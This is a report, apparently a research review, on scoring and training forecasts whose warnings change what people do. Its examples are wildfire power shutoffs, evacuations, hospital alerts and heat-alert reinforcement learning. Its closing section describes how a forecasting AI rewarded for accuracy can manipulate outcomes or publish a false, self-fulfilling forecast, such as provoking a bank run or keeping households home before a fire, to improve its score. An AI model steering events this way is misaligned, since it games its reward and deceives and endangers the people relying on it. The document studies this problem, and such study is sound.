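### Estimates from fires that did start

Researchers can also estimate what PG&E prevented by counting real fires on comparable lines. Warner and colleagues trained a model on ignitions from 2015 to 2019, before most of PG&E's safety programs began, to estimate how likely each line was to start a fire on each day without those programs. They then compared lines and days with similar estimated risk but different precautions.

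The researchers focused on *fast-trip settings*, which make the equipment on a power line more sensitive, so that it cuts the current as soon as something touches the wire. PG&E turns these on when fire danger is high, which creates the same confounding as an evacuation order. Across all days and all lines in high-risk areas, the settings seemed to reduce ignitions by 32%, but that could be due to chance. Comparing lines with similar risk raised the estimate to 58%. Including only high-risk days raised it to 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 90%.

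The last comparison is the fairest, but it mostly compares earlier years with later ones, because PG&E turned the settings on across all its high-risk areas in 2022. Anything else that changed around then could have affected the result. The interval also doesn't account for error in the risk model. Warner and colleagues estimate that, without any of the precautions, trees and branches hitting power lines would have caused 4.5 times as many ignitions in 2022 and 2023.

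*Quantifying the Economic Value of Active Grid Response in High Fire-Risk Areas* (Calderon, 2026) examines monitoring devices that PG&E has added to some lines. It uses *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change on lines that got the devices with the change on lines that didn't. If ignitions fell from 10 to 4 on the first group and from 10 to 8 on the second, the method would estimate that the devices halved ignitions on the first group, from the 8 expected without them to 4. The study estimated that the devices reduced ignitions by 48% while the fast-trip settings were on. The method works only if ignitions would have changed by the same proportion in both groups without the devices.

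Neither study estimates the effect of shutoffs. Warner and colleagues reasonably assume that a branch can't start a fire on a line with no power. The number of ignitions a shutoff prevents is therefore the number the model predicts would have happened with the power on. Researchers can test that prediction only on similar days when the power stayed on, and each additional shutoff leaves fewer of those days.

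These studies count ignitions and the simulations estimate losses, so their results aren't directly comparable. The ignition counts are better evidence that PG&E's precautions prevent fires, but they can't show how large those fires would have been.

### Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff

If PG&E always cut power above a certain risk score, researchers could use a *regression discontinuity* design, which would compare lines just above the cutoff with lines just below it. These lines face almost the same danger, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the cutoff is probably due to the shutoff. But PG&E says no single threshold requires it to cut power. Ignitions are also rare. In the high-risk comparison by Warner and colleagues, the average estimated risk was about 0.2% per line per day, so leaving 1,000 such lines on for a day would cause about two fires.

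Hospitals have more events to count. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration (2024)* studied the Epic Deterioration Index, an AI score that triggers an alert to nurses and doctors when a patient's score passes a threshold. The main analysis used 963 of the 9,938 patients admitted to four wards of one hospital. The outcome was an escalation, defined as a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

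At the threshold, the alerts reduced the risk of an escalation by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1), so the true benefit could be very small or very large. The researchers found no jump at the threshold in the other patient characteristics they measured, which makes the comparison more credible. But the comparison covers only patients near the threshold, and the alert might do less for very sick patients whom staff would have noticed anyway. Also, two of the three outcomes are decisions by staff. If the alert brought a doctor to the bedside, a nurse might have had less reason to call the rapid response team, even if the patient was no better off.

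This design is ethical for evacuations because it only analyzes decisions that officials have already made. Officials rarely use a fixed score to decide whom to evacuate, but the edge of an evacuation zone can serve as the cutoff. In Altadena, the first orders stopped at Lake Avenue, and people on the other side got none for eight hours. Researchers with precise phone locations could compare how many households evacuated from the few blocks on each side of the avenue. Facebook's location data, grouped into squares 2.4 kilometers wide, is too coarse for this.

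The comparison would have two opposing biases. Some people west of the avenue may have left when they saw their neighbors go, which would make the order look less effective. Others may have stayed because they took the lack of an order as a sign of safety, which would make it look more effective.

### Randomizing whole groups

In a *cluster randomized* trial, researchers randomly assign groups, such as hospital wards or towns, to get a new system or to continue as before. The CONCERN trial did this with hospital wards at two sites. Its software searches patient records for signs that nurses are worried, such as vital signs checked every two hours when the ward requires checks only every six. Each hour it gives the patient a green, yellow or red score, which nurses and doctors on the ward can see.

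The score might therefore predict well but only repeat what nurses already know, as the Epic sepsis model often did with doctors. To test whether showing the score helps, the trial compared patient outcomes in the two groups. Amusa, Okunola and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, report that mortality was 35.6% lower with CONCERN and hospital stays were 11.2% shorter. They also list a trial of another digital warning system that found no change in deaths, length of stay or intensive care admissions. The CONCERN trial is therefore good evidence that CONCERN helps patients, but not that early warning scores do so in general.

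*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) reports that many patients in the trial moved between wards, so the researchers dropped their planned ward-by-ward analysis and compared individual hospital stays instead. A patient who spent time in both kinds of ward would blur the comparison. An evacuation trial would face a similar problem because warnings spread between neighborhoods, so it would need to randomize larger areas, such as counties.

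Nurses might also have changed their record-keeping once a score depended on it. For this reason, the researchers had planned to update the model every three months, but a check partway through showed no need, so they kept the same version throughout.

Researchers can't ethically withhold an evacuation order at random from people whom officials believe to be in a fire's path. They could instead randomize an addition to the existing warnings, as the Bihar trial did with its volunteers. They could also use a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every county eventually gets a new forecasting tool, but in random order. This design seems acceptable if the tool can't go everywhere at once, nobody yet knows whether it helps, and the counties still waiting keep their current warnings.

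Deaths are too rare to be the main outcome of such a trial. If each of 50 counties had one major fire every ten years, there would be about five a year across the trial, and one unusually deadly fire could determine the result. A more practical trial would include smaller fires and measure how soon officials sent an evacuation order after the fire was detected, or how many households had left an hour later. It would show whether the tool improved the response, but researchers would need other evidence to estimate how many lives that saved.

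### Forecasts for stated scenarios

Forecasters can also say which action each forecast assumes. Before a fire reaches a neighborhood, a model might forecast how many households will still be at home if officials order an evacuation by 8 p.m., and how many if they don't. Afterward, the agency scores only the forecast for the scenario that occurred, so a warning that works no longer counts as an error.

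In this invented example, officials order everyone out of the canyons and nobody out of the valley:

| Households still at home | Forecast with an order | Actual | Forecast without an order | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canyons | 15% | 15% | 80% | Unknown |
| Valley | 10% | Unknown | 50% | 50% |

Both forecasts the agency can score are exactly right. The model also implies that the order got an extra 65% of canyon households to leave, but the agency can't test this from the record. If only 30% would have stayed without an order, the true effect would be 15 percentage points and the model's score would be the same. A model could even exaggerate the danger of not acting without anyone finding out, because officials who believed it would always act.

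To learn the effect of an order, an agency needs similar neighborhoods where officials made different choices. These are most likely to be borderline cases, where reasonable officials might disagree. If the agency knows how likely each choice was, it can correct for some choices being rarer than others. For example, if officials leave a certain kind of neighborhood without an order 20% of the time, each neighborhood of that kind left without one should count five times when the agency scores the no-order forecasts.

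The scenario a forecast assumes may need to include the weather as well as the action. In July 2026 PG&E warned 2,618 customers of a power shutoff that it then canceled. Their lines stayed on, so PG&E could score a forecast of what would happen with the power on. But if it canceled because the wind was weaker than expected, a lack of fires there would be little evidence that the lines it did shut off would have been safe to leave on. A more useful forecast would give the chance of an ignition if the power stays on and gusts reach 50 miles per hour.

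This design is the easiest to adopt for evacuations because it changes only what forecasters write down. They must record every forecast before the event, including those for actions that officials are unlikely to choose.

### A small fire that an AI camera found early

AI fire detection is harder to score because its supporters often have only one success to cite. Near Cherry Grove, Oregon, an AI camera raised the alarm about a fire half an hour before the first 911 call. If crews kept a fire like this to two acres, the camera's maker might say the camera had prevented a disaster.

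Most fires stay small anyway. Among PG&E's ignitions, 95.5% never grew beyond ten acres. If early detection halved the share that did, 97.75% would stay small. A fire is almost as likely to stay small without the camera as with it, so one small fire is almost no evidence that the camera helped. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 1,000 fires with early detection and 1,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large an effect. PG&E's lines would take about four years to start 2,000 fires.

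Simulating the fire for 24 hours without firefighters, as PG&E does after a shutoff, would greatly overstate the camera's benefit, because without the camera somebody would have called 911 half an hour later and crews would have gone then. If a fire spreads outward at a steady speed, its area grows with the square of the time since it started, so a fire found after 20 minutes is about a sixth of the size it would be after 50. The half hour matters most in intermediate conditions, because crews could probably stop either fire on a calm day and might have stopped neither in the worst winds of the Kincade Fire.

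Counting every AI-detected fire that stayed small as a success would overstate the system's benefit, because a sensitive camera also finds fires that would have gone out before anyone noticed them. A fairer study would include every known fire in an area, however people learned of it, and compare the fires' sizes when the first crew arrived. Researchers could also compare fires just inside the cameras' range with fires just outside it, or install new cameras in a random order. They shouldn't hold back an alert about a real fire to create a control group.

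### A scorecard with three parts

An agency can avoid many of these problems by separately scoring the hazard forecast, the response and the harm avoided. The table applies this to two of the cases above.

| | October 2019 power shutoff | Eaton Fire evacuation |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard accuracy:** did the forecast match the physical event? | Forecasters expected gusts of up to about 80 mph, and numerous weather stations recorded stronger ones | Officials had no usable forecast of the fire's spread and did not expect it to move west when it did |
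| **Response:** what did people and agencies do, and when? | PG&E cut power to about 941,000 customers, for 55 hours on average | An average of about 40% of people had left areas under orders at the peak; the first orders west of Lake Avenue came at 3:25 a.m. |
| **Harm avoided:** how much worse would a stated alternative have been? | Probably some fires, but there is no reliable total, and nobody has subtracted the harm from the outage | No reliable estimate; 18 of the 19 deaths were in the west, where orders came late, but the fire also behaved differently there |

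The usual measures of accuracy work for the first part if the response can't change the hazard. When it can, as with a shutoff or a fire that crews are fighting, the agency should score forecasts for stated scenarios. The second part needs records of when each message went out and when people left. To judge whether the warning caused people to leave, the agency also needs a comparison group, such as households just outside the zone.

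The third part should be a range, and the agency should name the alternative it's comparing with. For the 2019 shutoff, it could show how the estimate changes depending on whether one fault in 80 or one in four starts a fire, and whether crews fight those fires. The agency should subtract the harm that the response caused, and someone outside the agency should check the calculation.

If the parts were combined into one score, an accurate forecast that nobody heard could score the same as an inaccurate one that everybody obeyed, and the agency couldn't tell whether to improve its alerts or its model. After a single event, the range for harm avoided will often be so wide that the agency should leave that part blank.

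## How should a model be trained when its warnings will change behaviour?

A model trained in the ordinary way on past emergencies predicts what happens under the warnings officials used to send. Developers have four main ways to train a model that stays useful when the warnings change.

| Approach | Inputs | Objective | Data needed | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate hazard and response models | Conditions, plus the action officials are considering | Accurate predictions for each possible action | Similar cases in which officials acted differently | It confuses the effect of an order with the danger that prompted it |
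| Published forecast as an input | Conditions, plus the forecast people saw | Accurate predictions under a new set of forecasts | A log of past forecasts that vary in ways the conditions don't explain | Many different explanations fit the records equally well |
| Simulation of the whole system | Rules for the hazard, households and roads | A realistic evacuation, then the best plan within it | Surveys, traffic counts and past evacuations to set and check the rules | Errors in the rules carry over to every result |
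| Learned warning policy | Today's conditions and recent warnings | The least harm over a whole season | Many seasons of decisions, or a model that stands in for them | It favors warnings whose benefits that model overestimates |

### Separate models of the hazard and the response

Suppose a hazard model gives a fire a 30% chance of reaching a canyon with 1,000 households tonight. A response model predicts that 15% of households will still be at home if officials order an evacuation, and 80% if they don't. Multiplying these figures gives an average of 45 households in the fire's path with an order and 240 without one. These predictions are *action-conditional* because each assumes a particular decision by officials. A successful evacuation doesn't spoil the hazard model's training data, because developers train that model on where the fire went, not on who died.

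The multiplication can give the wrong answer because fast fires are more likely to reach the canyon and also give people less time to leave. If 30% of households are still at home on the nights when fire arrives after an order, the answer is 90 households, not 45. The response model therefore needs the fire's speed as an input, and the hazard model needs the number of crews if they might stop the fire.

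Heat is a simpler hazard because nobody can fight the weather. Considine, Nethery and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Heat Alert Issuance with Reinforcement Learning*, built an action-conditional model of hospital admissions during hot weather:

admission rate = λ × (1 − a × τ)

Here λ is the admission rate the model predicts without an alert, a is 1 if the National Weather Service issues an alert and 0 if it doesn't, and τ is the share of admissions that an alert prevents. Both λ and τ depend on the county, the weather and recent alerts. If the model predicts 50 admissions on a hot day without an alert and τ is 2%, it predicts 49 with one. The team fitted the model to alerts, weather and records from Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, in 761 counties from 2006 to 2016.

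The team left out heat stroke and fluid disorders because an earlier study had found more of these admissions on days with alerts. That study attributed the increase to alerts helping people recognize the symptoms and seek care. If so, an alert can raise the number of recorded cases without making anyone sicker. The exclusion is reasonable, but it removes the illnesses that heat causes most directly. The model also requires τ to be above zero, so it can't be used to test whether alerts work at all. Studies that have tested this have had mixed results.

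Predicting the outcome of each action misses some of a forecast's effects. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a bank that charges some customers more because it forecasts a higher risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. The bank can fix this by predicting the risk at each interest rate. But customers may also change their finances to suit the model, and predicting the risk at each rate doesn't account for that. Similarly, residents may react to a published wildfire risk map whether or not officials order them to leave.

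### The published forecast as an input

A developer can account for such reactions by training a model to predict the outcome from both the conditions and the forecast people saw. To predict outcomes under a new forecasting model, the developer replaces the old forecasts with the new model's. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) analyzes when this method works.

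In a hypothetical county, each zone has a danger score x between 0 and 1, and officials publish a forecast f. The share of households that leave is 0.2 + 0.3x + 0.4f, so people respond partly to the danger they can see and partly to the forecast. The county has always published the danger score itself (f = x), so at least three formulas for the share that leaves fit its records perfectly. These formulas give very different shares for a zone with a danger score of 0.5 if officials publish a new model's forecast of 0.9.

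| Formula | What it implies | Predicted share leaving under the new forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.3x + 0.4f | Both matter (the truth) | 71% |
| 0.2 + 0.7x | The forecast has no effect | 55% |
| 0.2 + 0.7f | Only the forecast matters | 83% |

More records wouldn't help, because x and f are equal in every record. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved more generally that if the forecast is a fixed function of the other inputs, and nothing else is known about how people respond, no amount of data can separate the forecast's effect from the effects of those inputs. The data lack overlap, meaning that the same inputs never appear with different forecasts. Similarly, if an agency always sends crews to large fires near towns, it has no records of such fires without crews.

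Leaving the forecast out doesn't solve the problem, because the developer would then use the second formula, which is wrong by 16 percentage points here. That error is the strength of the response, 0.4, times the change in the forecast, also 0.4. The error is zero only if people ignore forecasts or the new model's forecasts match the old model's.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations in which developers can learn the effect:

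- *Random variation.* Suppose the county had added or subtracted 0.1 at random. Among zones with a danger score of 0.5, 59% of households would leave where it published 0.6 and 51% where it published 0.4. Dividing the 8-point difference in departures by the 20-point difference in forecasts gives the true effect, 0.4. These records say nothing directly about a forecast of 0.9, which the county never published for such a zone.
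- *Thresholds.* Suppose the county publishes only "high" or "low," and switches to "high" at a score of 0.5. A regression discontinuity comparison at that score then gives the label's effect. To apply the result to much safer or more dangerous zones, the developer has to assume that the label has the same effect everywhere.
- *A complicated forecast.* If departures rise in a straight line with danger but the county published x², any curve in the departures must come from the forecast.

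The last of these is the least convincing for evacuations. If people's fear rises more and more steeply as the visible danger grows, the method will attribute the effect of the flames to the forecast, and no one could detect the mistake from the records.

The researchers tested the approach on US census data with a simulated response to forecasts of income. When the old forecast was a fixed linear function of the other inputs, including it as an input made predictions of outcomes under a new model less accurate, because the fitted model attributed the whole outcome to the forecast. When the old forecasts contained even a little random noise, were rounded, or came from a more complicated model, including them worked about as well as training on data collected under the new forecasts. But the simulated responses had the form that the method assumes, so these tests can't show how well it would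 work in a real town.

Errors also grew as the new forecasts moved further from the old ones. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend changing a model gradually and collecting new data along the way. Like much of the theory, their analysis leaves out traffic and the other ways one household's forecast can affect its neighbors.

All of this requires the agency to keep its old forecasts. An emergency department that overwrites its risk map every hour loses the input developers would need. It should save each version, along with the time and who could see it.

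### Simulating a hurricane evacuation

A developer who already knew how people respond to warnings could avoid having to learn it from real emergencies. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that, with a detailed enough simulation, simple retraining could run for as many rounds as necessary without any real deployment. This would be a great advantage when fires come two years apart.

The Forecasting Laboratory for Exploring the Evacuation-system (FLEE) simulates how hurricane forecasts, household decisions and traffic affect one another in Florida. It is an *agent-based* model, in which each simulated household or official follows its own rules. Harris, Morss and Roebber (2023), in *What Improves Evacuations*, describe a version with 4.1 million households on a grid of 40 cells. It works as follows:

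1. Every six hours, each cell gets a new color-coded forecast of wind, storm surge and rain.
2. Emergency managers on the coast decide whether to order an evacuation. They consider the surge forecast, how long the area takes to clear and when strong winds will arrive.
3. Households decide whether to leave, based on the forecast, any order, and characteristics such as age, income and car ownership.
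4. Those who leave take up space on the highways. A household that can't find space for long enough gives up and stays.

The researchers compared FLEE's simulated evacuation with the real one for Hurricane Irma in 2017, the largest in US history. On Florida's east coast, the simulated and observed evacuation rates were both 20% to 40%. On the south and west coasts, the simulated rates were 50% to 60% and the observed rates were 40% to 70%. About 5.4 million people evacuated in the simulation, compared with a state estimate of 6.9 million. The researchers attribute much of the gap to people who went to local shelters.

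This test is weaker than it seems because the researchers had already adjusted FLEE to fit Irma and another hurricane, Dorian. For instance, they slowed the spread of information after too many simulated households left early. A fairer test would use a storm they hadn't used to adjust the model, and they suggest Hurricane Ian, which struck in 2022.

The researchers then changed one thing at a time. They also ran a version of Irma in which the same forecasts arrived over three days instead of seven. The table shows the share of households that wanted to leave but gave up because of traffic.

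| | Irma | Irma in three days |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.5% | 7.7% |
| Twice as many cars for the same number of people | 12.0% | 17.1% |
| Half as many cars | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Three extra lanes on every highway | 0.7% | 4.2% |

In the ordinary version of Irma, doubling the number of cars did far more harm than halving it did good. The benefit of extra lanes is less certain in that version, because FLEE's results vary from run to run and the researchers treat differences of up to about two percentage points as insignificant.

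In the Irma simulation, ordering evacuations 10 or 20 hours earlier or later changed the overall evacuation rate by less than one point, but the local effects were larger. Later orders raised the rate around Tampa Bay by 3% to 6% and lowered it around Jacksonville and on the northwest coast by 5% to 11%. The researchers count the drop as a benefit because the threat to Jacksonville had passed before managers needed to issue an order. Timing mattered more in some earlier models. We can also learn little about wildfires from these results, because people had three days even in the fast version of Irma, while the first homes in west Altadena burned within seven hours of the Eaton Fire's start.

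FLEE could give forecasting models a better training objective. *Exploring the impact of forecasts on evacuations using agent-based models* (Harris, 2023) proposes eventually using it to judge forecasts by their effect on society as well as by their errors. For example, two forecasts might each misplace a hurricane's track by 50 miles, but only one might cause a city's residents to evacuate unnecessarily. A developer could prefer the model whose forecasts got the most people out of danger.

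FLEE is currently too slow for this. One run takes three to five days on a personal computer, so 1,000 runs would take 8 to 14 years on one machine. *FLEE 2.0* (Harris, Morss and colleagues, 2025) doubled the spatial resolution and added more levels of risk, which makes the model more realistic but probably no faster. More computers would solve the speed problem but wouldn't correct the rules for household decisions. Some of those rules are the modelers' best guesses, and a forecasting model trained in FLEE would inherit any mistakes in them. Harris, Morss and Roebber think the approach could extend to wildfires, but that version would also have to simulate fire crews.

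### When a warning is worth its cost

Even a perfect model of the response doesn't settle when to send a warning. The standard answer is the *cost-loss rule*. Let C be the cost of acting on a warning, L the loss that acting would avoid if the event happened, and p the probability of the event. Without a warning, the expected avoidable loss is pL. With a warning that everyone follows, the cost is C whether or not the event happens. Officials should therefore warn when pL is greater than C, or when

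p > C / L

Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the rule to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10, responding costs $60. If a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the avoidable loss is $600. The boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, although nine out of ten warnings at that level would be false alarms.

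For an evacuation, L should include only the losses that leaving would prevent. It should exclude the value of houses that would burn whether or not anyone was inside. Suppose that evacuating a town costs $2 million in lost work, lodging and accidents, and would avoid $100 million in deaths and injuries if the fire arrived. Officials should order an evacuation once the risk reaches 2%. Someone who valued those deaths and injuries at $50 million would wait for 4%. A forecaster who publishes only "evacuate" or "don't evacuate" makes this choice for everyone, which is one reason Roulston and Smith prefer publishing probabilities.

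The rule still works if some people don't obey. If only half of the villagers ever respond, a warning's cost and savings are both halved, so the best threshold is still 10%. The best threshold changes only if the choice of threshold affects how many people respond.

### When false alarms lower compliance

A low threshold causes more false alarms, and these may make people less willing to respond. In the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model, forecasts are calibrated and spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the share of people who respond equals the threshold. If officials warn at 30%, for example, 30% of people respond. Applying this to the village gives these results:

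| Warn above | False alarm ratio | Share who respond | Average cost per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 10% | $276 |
| 30% | 35% | 30% | $231 |
| 59% | 21% | 59% | $199 |
| 80% | 10% | 80% | $223 |

The best threshold is now about 59%, compared with the 10% that the cost-loss rule recommends. Warning at 10% costs only slightly less than never warning, which costs $300. If everyone always responded, warning at 10% would cost $57, but most of that saving is lost even at the 59% threshold.

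When responding costs almost nothing, the best threshold in this model is about 58%. Roulston and Smith note that this is close to the 60% at which Britain's weather service issued early warnings of severe weather, which would be much too high if everyone complied. This might justify the 60% threshold, but it isn't evidence that people in Britain respond as the model assumes.

In the model, people are very sensitive to false alarms. The share who respond falls from 59% to 10% when the false alarm ratio rises from 21% to 45%. Tornado researchers found much weaker effects, when they found any. Trainor and colleagues estimated that each ten-point rise in the ratio lowers the odds of responding by 18%. If that holds for the villagers, and 80% of them respond when the threshold is 10%, the best threshold is only about 17% or 18%. Moving to it would cut the average cost by less than 2%. On this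 evidence, an agency would lose little by simply following the cost-loss rule.

Roulston and Smith also tried milder reactions and rarer events. With a cost-loss ratio of 1%, evenly spread forecasts and people who were only slightly put off by false alarms, the best threshold was about 30%, and using it cut costs by more than half. The gain was below 5% when confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms, because such people respond only to near-certain forecasts and there were hardly any to send.

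In this model, people respond to the threshold as if they had always known it. In *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022) instead let trust change after each event. In their simulation of flood warnings, trust ranges from 0 to 1, normally rising by 0.1 after a correct warning and falling by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood. The community's memory of past floods fades by half in about 25 years. Preparedness is the average of trust and memory. When a warning comes before a flood, full preparedness prevents 80% of the damage.

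Suppose trust is 0.8 and memory is 0.4, so preparedness is 0.6. A flood with a warning then causes 38% of the damage it would have caused without one. Three false alarms in a row would reduce trust to 0.5 and preparedness to 0.45, and the same flood would cause 48%, even if memory did not fade. Sawada and colleagues call this later damage an "implicit cost" of false alarms. Because of this cost, forecasters do better with a fairly high warning threshold even when acting on a warning is free. If false alarms had no such effect, forecasters in that case would do best to warn at almost any risk.

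The best threshold was higher when false alarms damaged trust much more than missed floods did. The choice of threshold mattered more in places with high levees, where floods are so rare that people forget them and forecasters have few chances to win back trust with a correct warning. Allowing for trust also mattered more when forecasts were more accurate, because with inaccurate forecasts the threshold has to be set mainly to avoid gross errors.

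Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that the rules for trust behind these conclusions lack full empirical support. Losses changed little near the best threshold, so a small mistake in choosing it would do little harm. The simulated floods happen whether or not anyone acts, so the model leaves out the trust that a wildfire system could lose when crews stop a fire it warned about.

### Learning a policy for a whole summer

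The cost-loss rule treats each warning as a separate decision, but an alert today may make people less responsive to one next week. *Reinforcement learning* trains software to make linked decisions like these. The software tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually finds a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions that earns a high total reward.

Considine and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide when to issue heat alerts from May to September. Each day the software either issues an alert or doesn't, based on the heat index (a measure of heat and humidity) relative to what is normal for the county, the recent history of alerts and the number of alerts it has left. Its reward is higher when the hospitalization model predicts fewer admissions. To limit alert fatigue, the researchers capped its alerts at the number the Weather Service issued in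 that county that summer. They could replay real weather in training because an alert doesn't change the temperature. This wouldn't work for a wildfire if the software's warnings affected where crews went, because crews can change how the fire spreads.

The study trained policies for 30 counties and tested them on three summers left out of training. The table shows the median difference from the Weather Service's actual alerts, on the study's reward scale. Positive numbers mean fewer predicted admissions.

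| Policy | Median difference |
|---|---|
| Best standard reinforcement learning method | −0.063 |
| Best method when limited to very hot days | 0.042 |
| Alert on every very hot day until none are left | 0.030 |
| Alert on the hottest days, chosen with hindsight | 0.022 |
| Alert on random days | −0.015 |

The standard methods did worse than random alerts because they used up their alerts too early in the summer. They improved on the Weather Service only after the researchers stopped them from issuing alerts on milder days. Most of the improvement came from this restriction, since a simple rule with the same kind of limit did almost as well. The simple rule's results also varied less from county to county. The learned policy spread its alerts out more, and its advantage was greatest in counties with few alerts to issue, long heat waves and large day-to-day differences in how well alerts worked.

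The researchers roughly estimate that using the learned policy nationwide would prevent 222 hospital admissions a year among people on Medicare. The 95% confidence interval runs from 491 more admissions to 1,131 fewer, so the policy might do harm. The estimate also comes from the same hospitalization model that supplied the rewards in training. The researchers tested the policy on three summers of unfamiliar weather, but without an independent measure of how alerts affect admissions. If the model overestimates the benefit of alerts in early summer, the policy will issue too many then, and the test will count them as successes.

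Because the number of alerts is fixed, the comparison with the Weather Service is fair, but the study can't show how many alerts a county should issue. The researchers suggest basing the limit on practical constraints, such as how often a city can afford to open its cooling centers.

Officials may also want reasons before they follow a recommendation. *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents, based on language models, that explain their decisions as well as optimizing them, and it includes heat alerts as one of the problems. An explanation would make it easier to notice that a policy was saving alerts for a heat wave no longer in the forecast, but it wouldn't correct a reward that measured the wrong thing.

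### How far officials may experiment

The best heat-alert policies were partly random. On a given day, the software might have a 30% chance of issuing an alert. When the researchers made it always choose the more likely action, the best policy's median difference fell from 0.042 to −0.886. They ask whether the public would accept alerts that depend partly on chance, and suggest that the software could instead report its probability to a human forecaster. But a forecaster who issued an alert whenever the probability was above 50% would make the same decisions as the version that performed much worse.

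Adding randomness to forecasts also helps developers learn, because it creates variation that fixed forecasts lack. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues acknowledge that decision-makers may have good reasons to avoid this, including the welfare of the people affected. Lenders, for instance, can't assign interest rates at random to find out which customers will default.

An agency can use the cost-loss rule to estimate how much an experiment would cost. In the village, warning and not warning have the same expected cost when the chance of a wolf is exactly 10%, so choosing between them at random adds no cost on average. At 12%, withholding a warning costs $12 more on average than giving one, and at 50% it costs $240 more. The agency could therefore limit random choices to a narrow band around its threshold, which is also where the regression discontinuity method gets its evidence.

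This argument is reasonable for heat alerts on borderline days, but much weaker for evacuations. It assumes the forecast is right. If the model forecasts a 12% chance and the true chance is 40%, withholding the warning costs $180 rather than $12. Wildfire models are least reliable in the conditions that kill the most people. Averaging also ignores who is harmed and who benefits. A family that dies because its warning was randomly withheld gains nothing from the better forecasts that other towns receive later.

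Officials could reduce this risk by randomizing only in the safer direction. Everyone above the threshold would get a warning, and a random selection of areas just below it would get a voluntary one. Some people would still leave unnecessarily and might be slower to leave next time. Using a legally binding order in such an experiment would also be wrong, because people who stayed could face criminal charges for disobeying an order that was assigned at random.

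To create variation in its published forecasts, an agency could take two models it considers equally good and choose at random which one's forecast to publish in each area. This would be more honest than adding random noise to a probability, because every published number would be a real estimate rather than one officials didn't believe. Developers could then compare places where the two models disagreed. If either model predicted serious danger, officials should warn people regardless of which forecast they had chosen to publish.

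Agencies can also learn from existing variation in warnings. Considine and Tec note in *Optimizing Heat Alert Issuance with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a talk about the same project, that heat alerts depend heavily on the discretion of local Weather Service offices, so similar days can have different alerts. Agencies can use this variation without withholding warnings, but only if the offices' reasons for issuing alerts are unrelated to the danger or are on record.

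## Should an AI that influences events be rewarded for accurate forecasts?

Considine and colleagues rewarded their heat-alert software for preventing hospital admissions. Developers usually reward a forecasting model for accuracy instead. When a forecast affects its own outcome, this can also reward the model for influencing events to match its forecast, although accuracy seems a safer goal because it doesn't directly reward changing what people do.

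In the earlier example of a town where families do whatever they hear others will do, 5% of households leave if officials publish a 5% chance that a household will evacuate, and 70% leave if they publish 70%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the expected squared error is 0.0475 for the first and 0.21 for the second. A system choosing between these forecasts to minimize this error would publish 5%. Out of 1,000 households, 950 would then be at home when the fire came, compared with 300 under the 70% forecast.

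Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use a standard formula that explains the difference. If f is the published forecast and p is the true probability once people have heard it, then

expected squared error = (p − f)² + p(1 − p)

The first term measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and is largest when p is 50%. Forecasters who can't affect the outcome, such as astronomers, can reduce only the first term, so they get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. This makes squared error a *proper scoring rule*. A forecaster who can affect the outcome can also reduce the second term by making people more predictable.

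The score doesn't inherently reward keeping people at home. If the higher forecast were 98% and also came true, its error would be 0.0196, and the same system would cause the town to evacuate.

### When the most accurate forecast is false

In this town, the system at least publishes a true number. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked whether rewarding accuracy generally leads to true forecasts. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once the forecast is public.

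In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Their formula for the readers' response gives these results:

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

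The first three forecasts are honest. The fourth is false and makes a run almost certain, but it has the lowest error of any forecast the AI could publish.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only an honest forecast scores best when forecasts have no influence) fails in this way for some responses. If people's response changes smoothly with the forecast and isn't a special case, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, except possibly at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. The error was mild in the household example with three targets, where the best-scoring forecast was only four points too high. In simulations with five possible outcomes and random responses, errors of more than 5% to 10% were common. Real responses aren't random, so an agency can't use these figures to estimate its own errors.

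For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can be designed to bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the designer likes, if there is a known limit on how strongly people respond. But such a rule makes some mistakes matter enormously more than others. The researchers imagine paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents near 50%. A model trained this way might forecast the less important probabilities poorly. With three or more outcomes, such as leaving early, leaving late and staying, no scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation of a yes-or-no outcome, and constructed a simple class of rules that discourages it.

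Even a rule that guarantees honesty would reward one of the two forecasts for the town more than the other. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, either the highest or the lowest honest forecast would receive the greatest reward, depending on the rule's design. The designer could therefore get the system to publish 70%, but only by deciding beforehand that more departures are better.

### How a real system could come to steer

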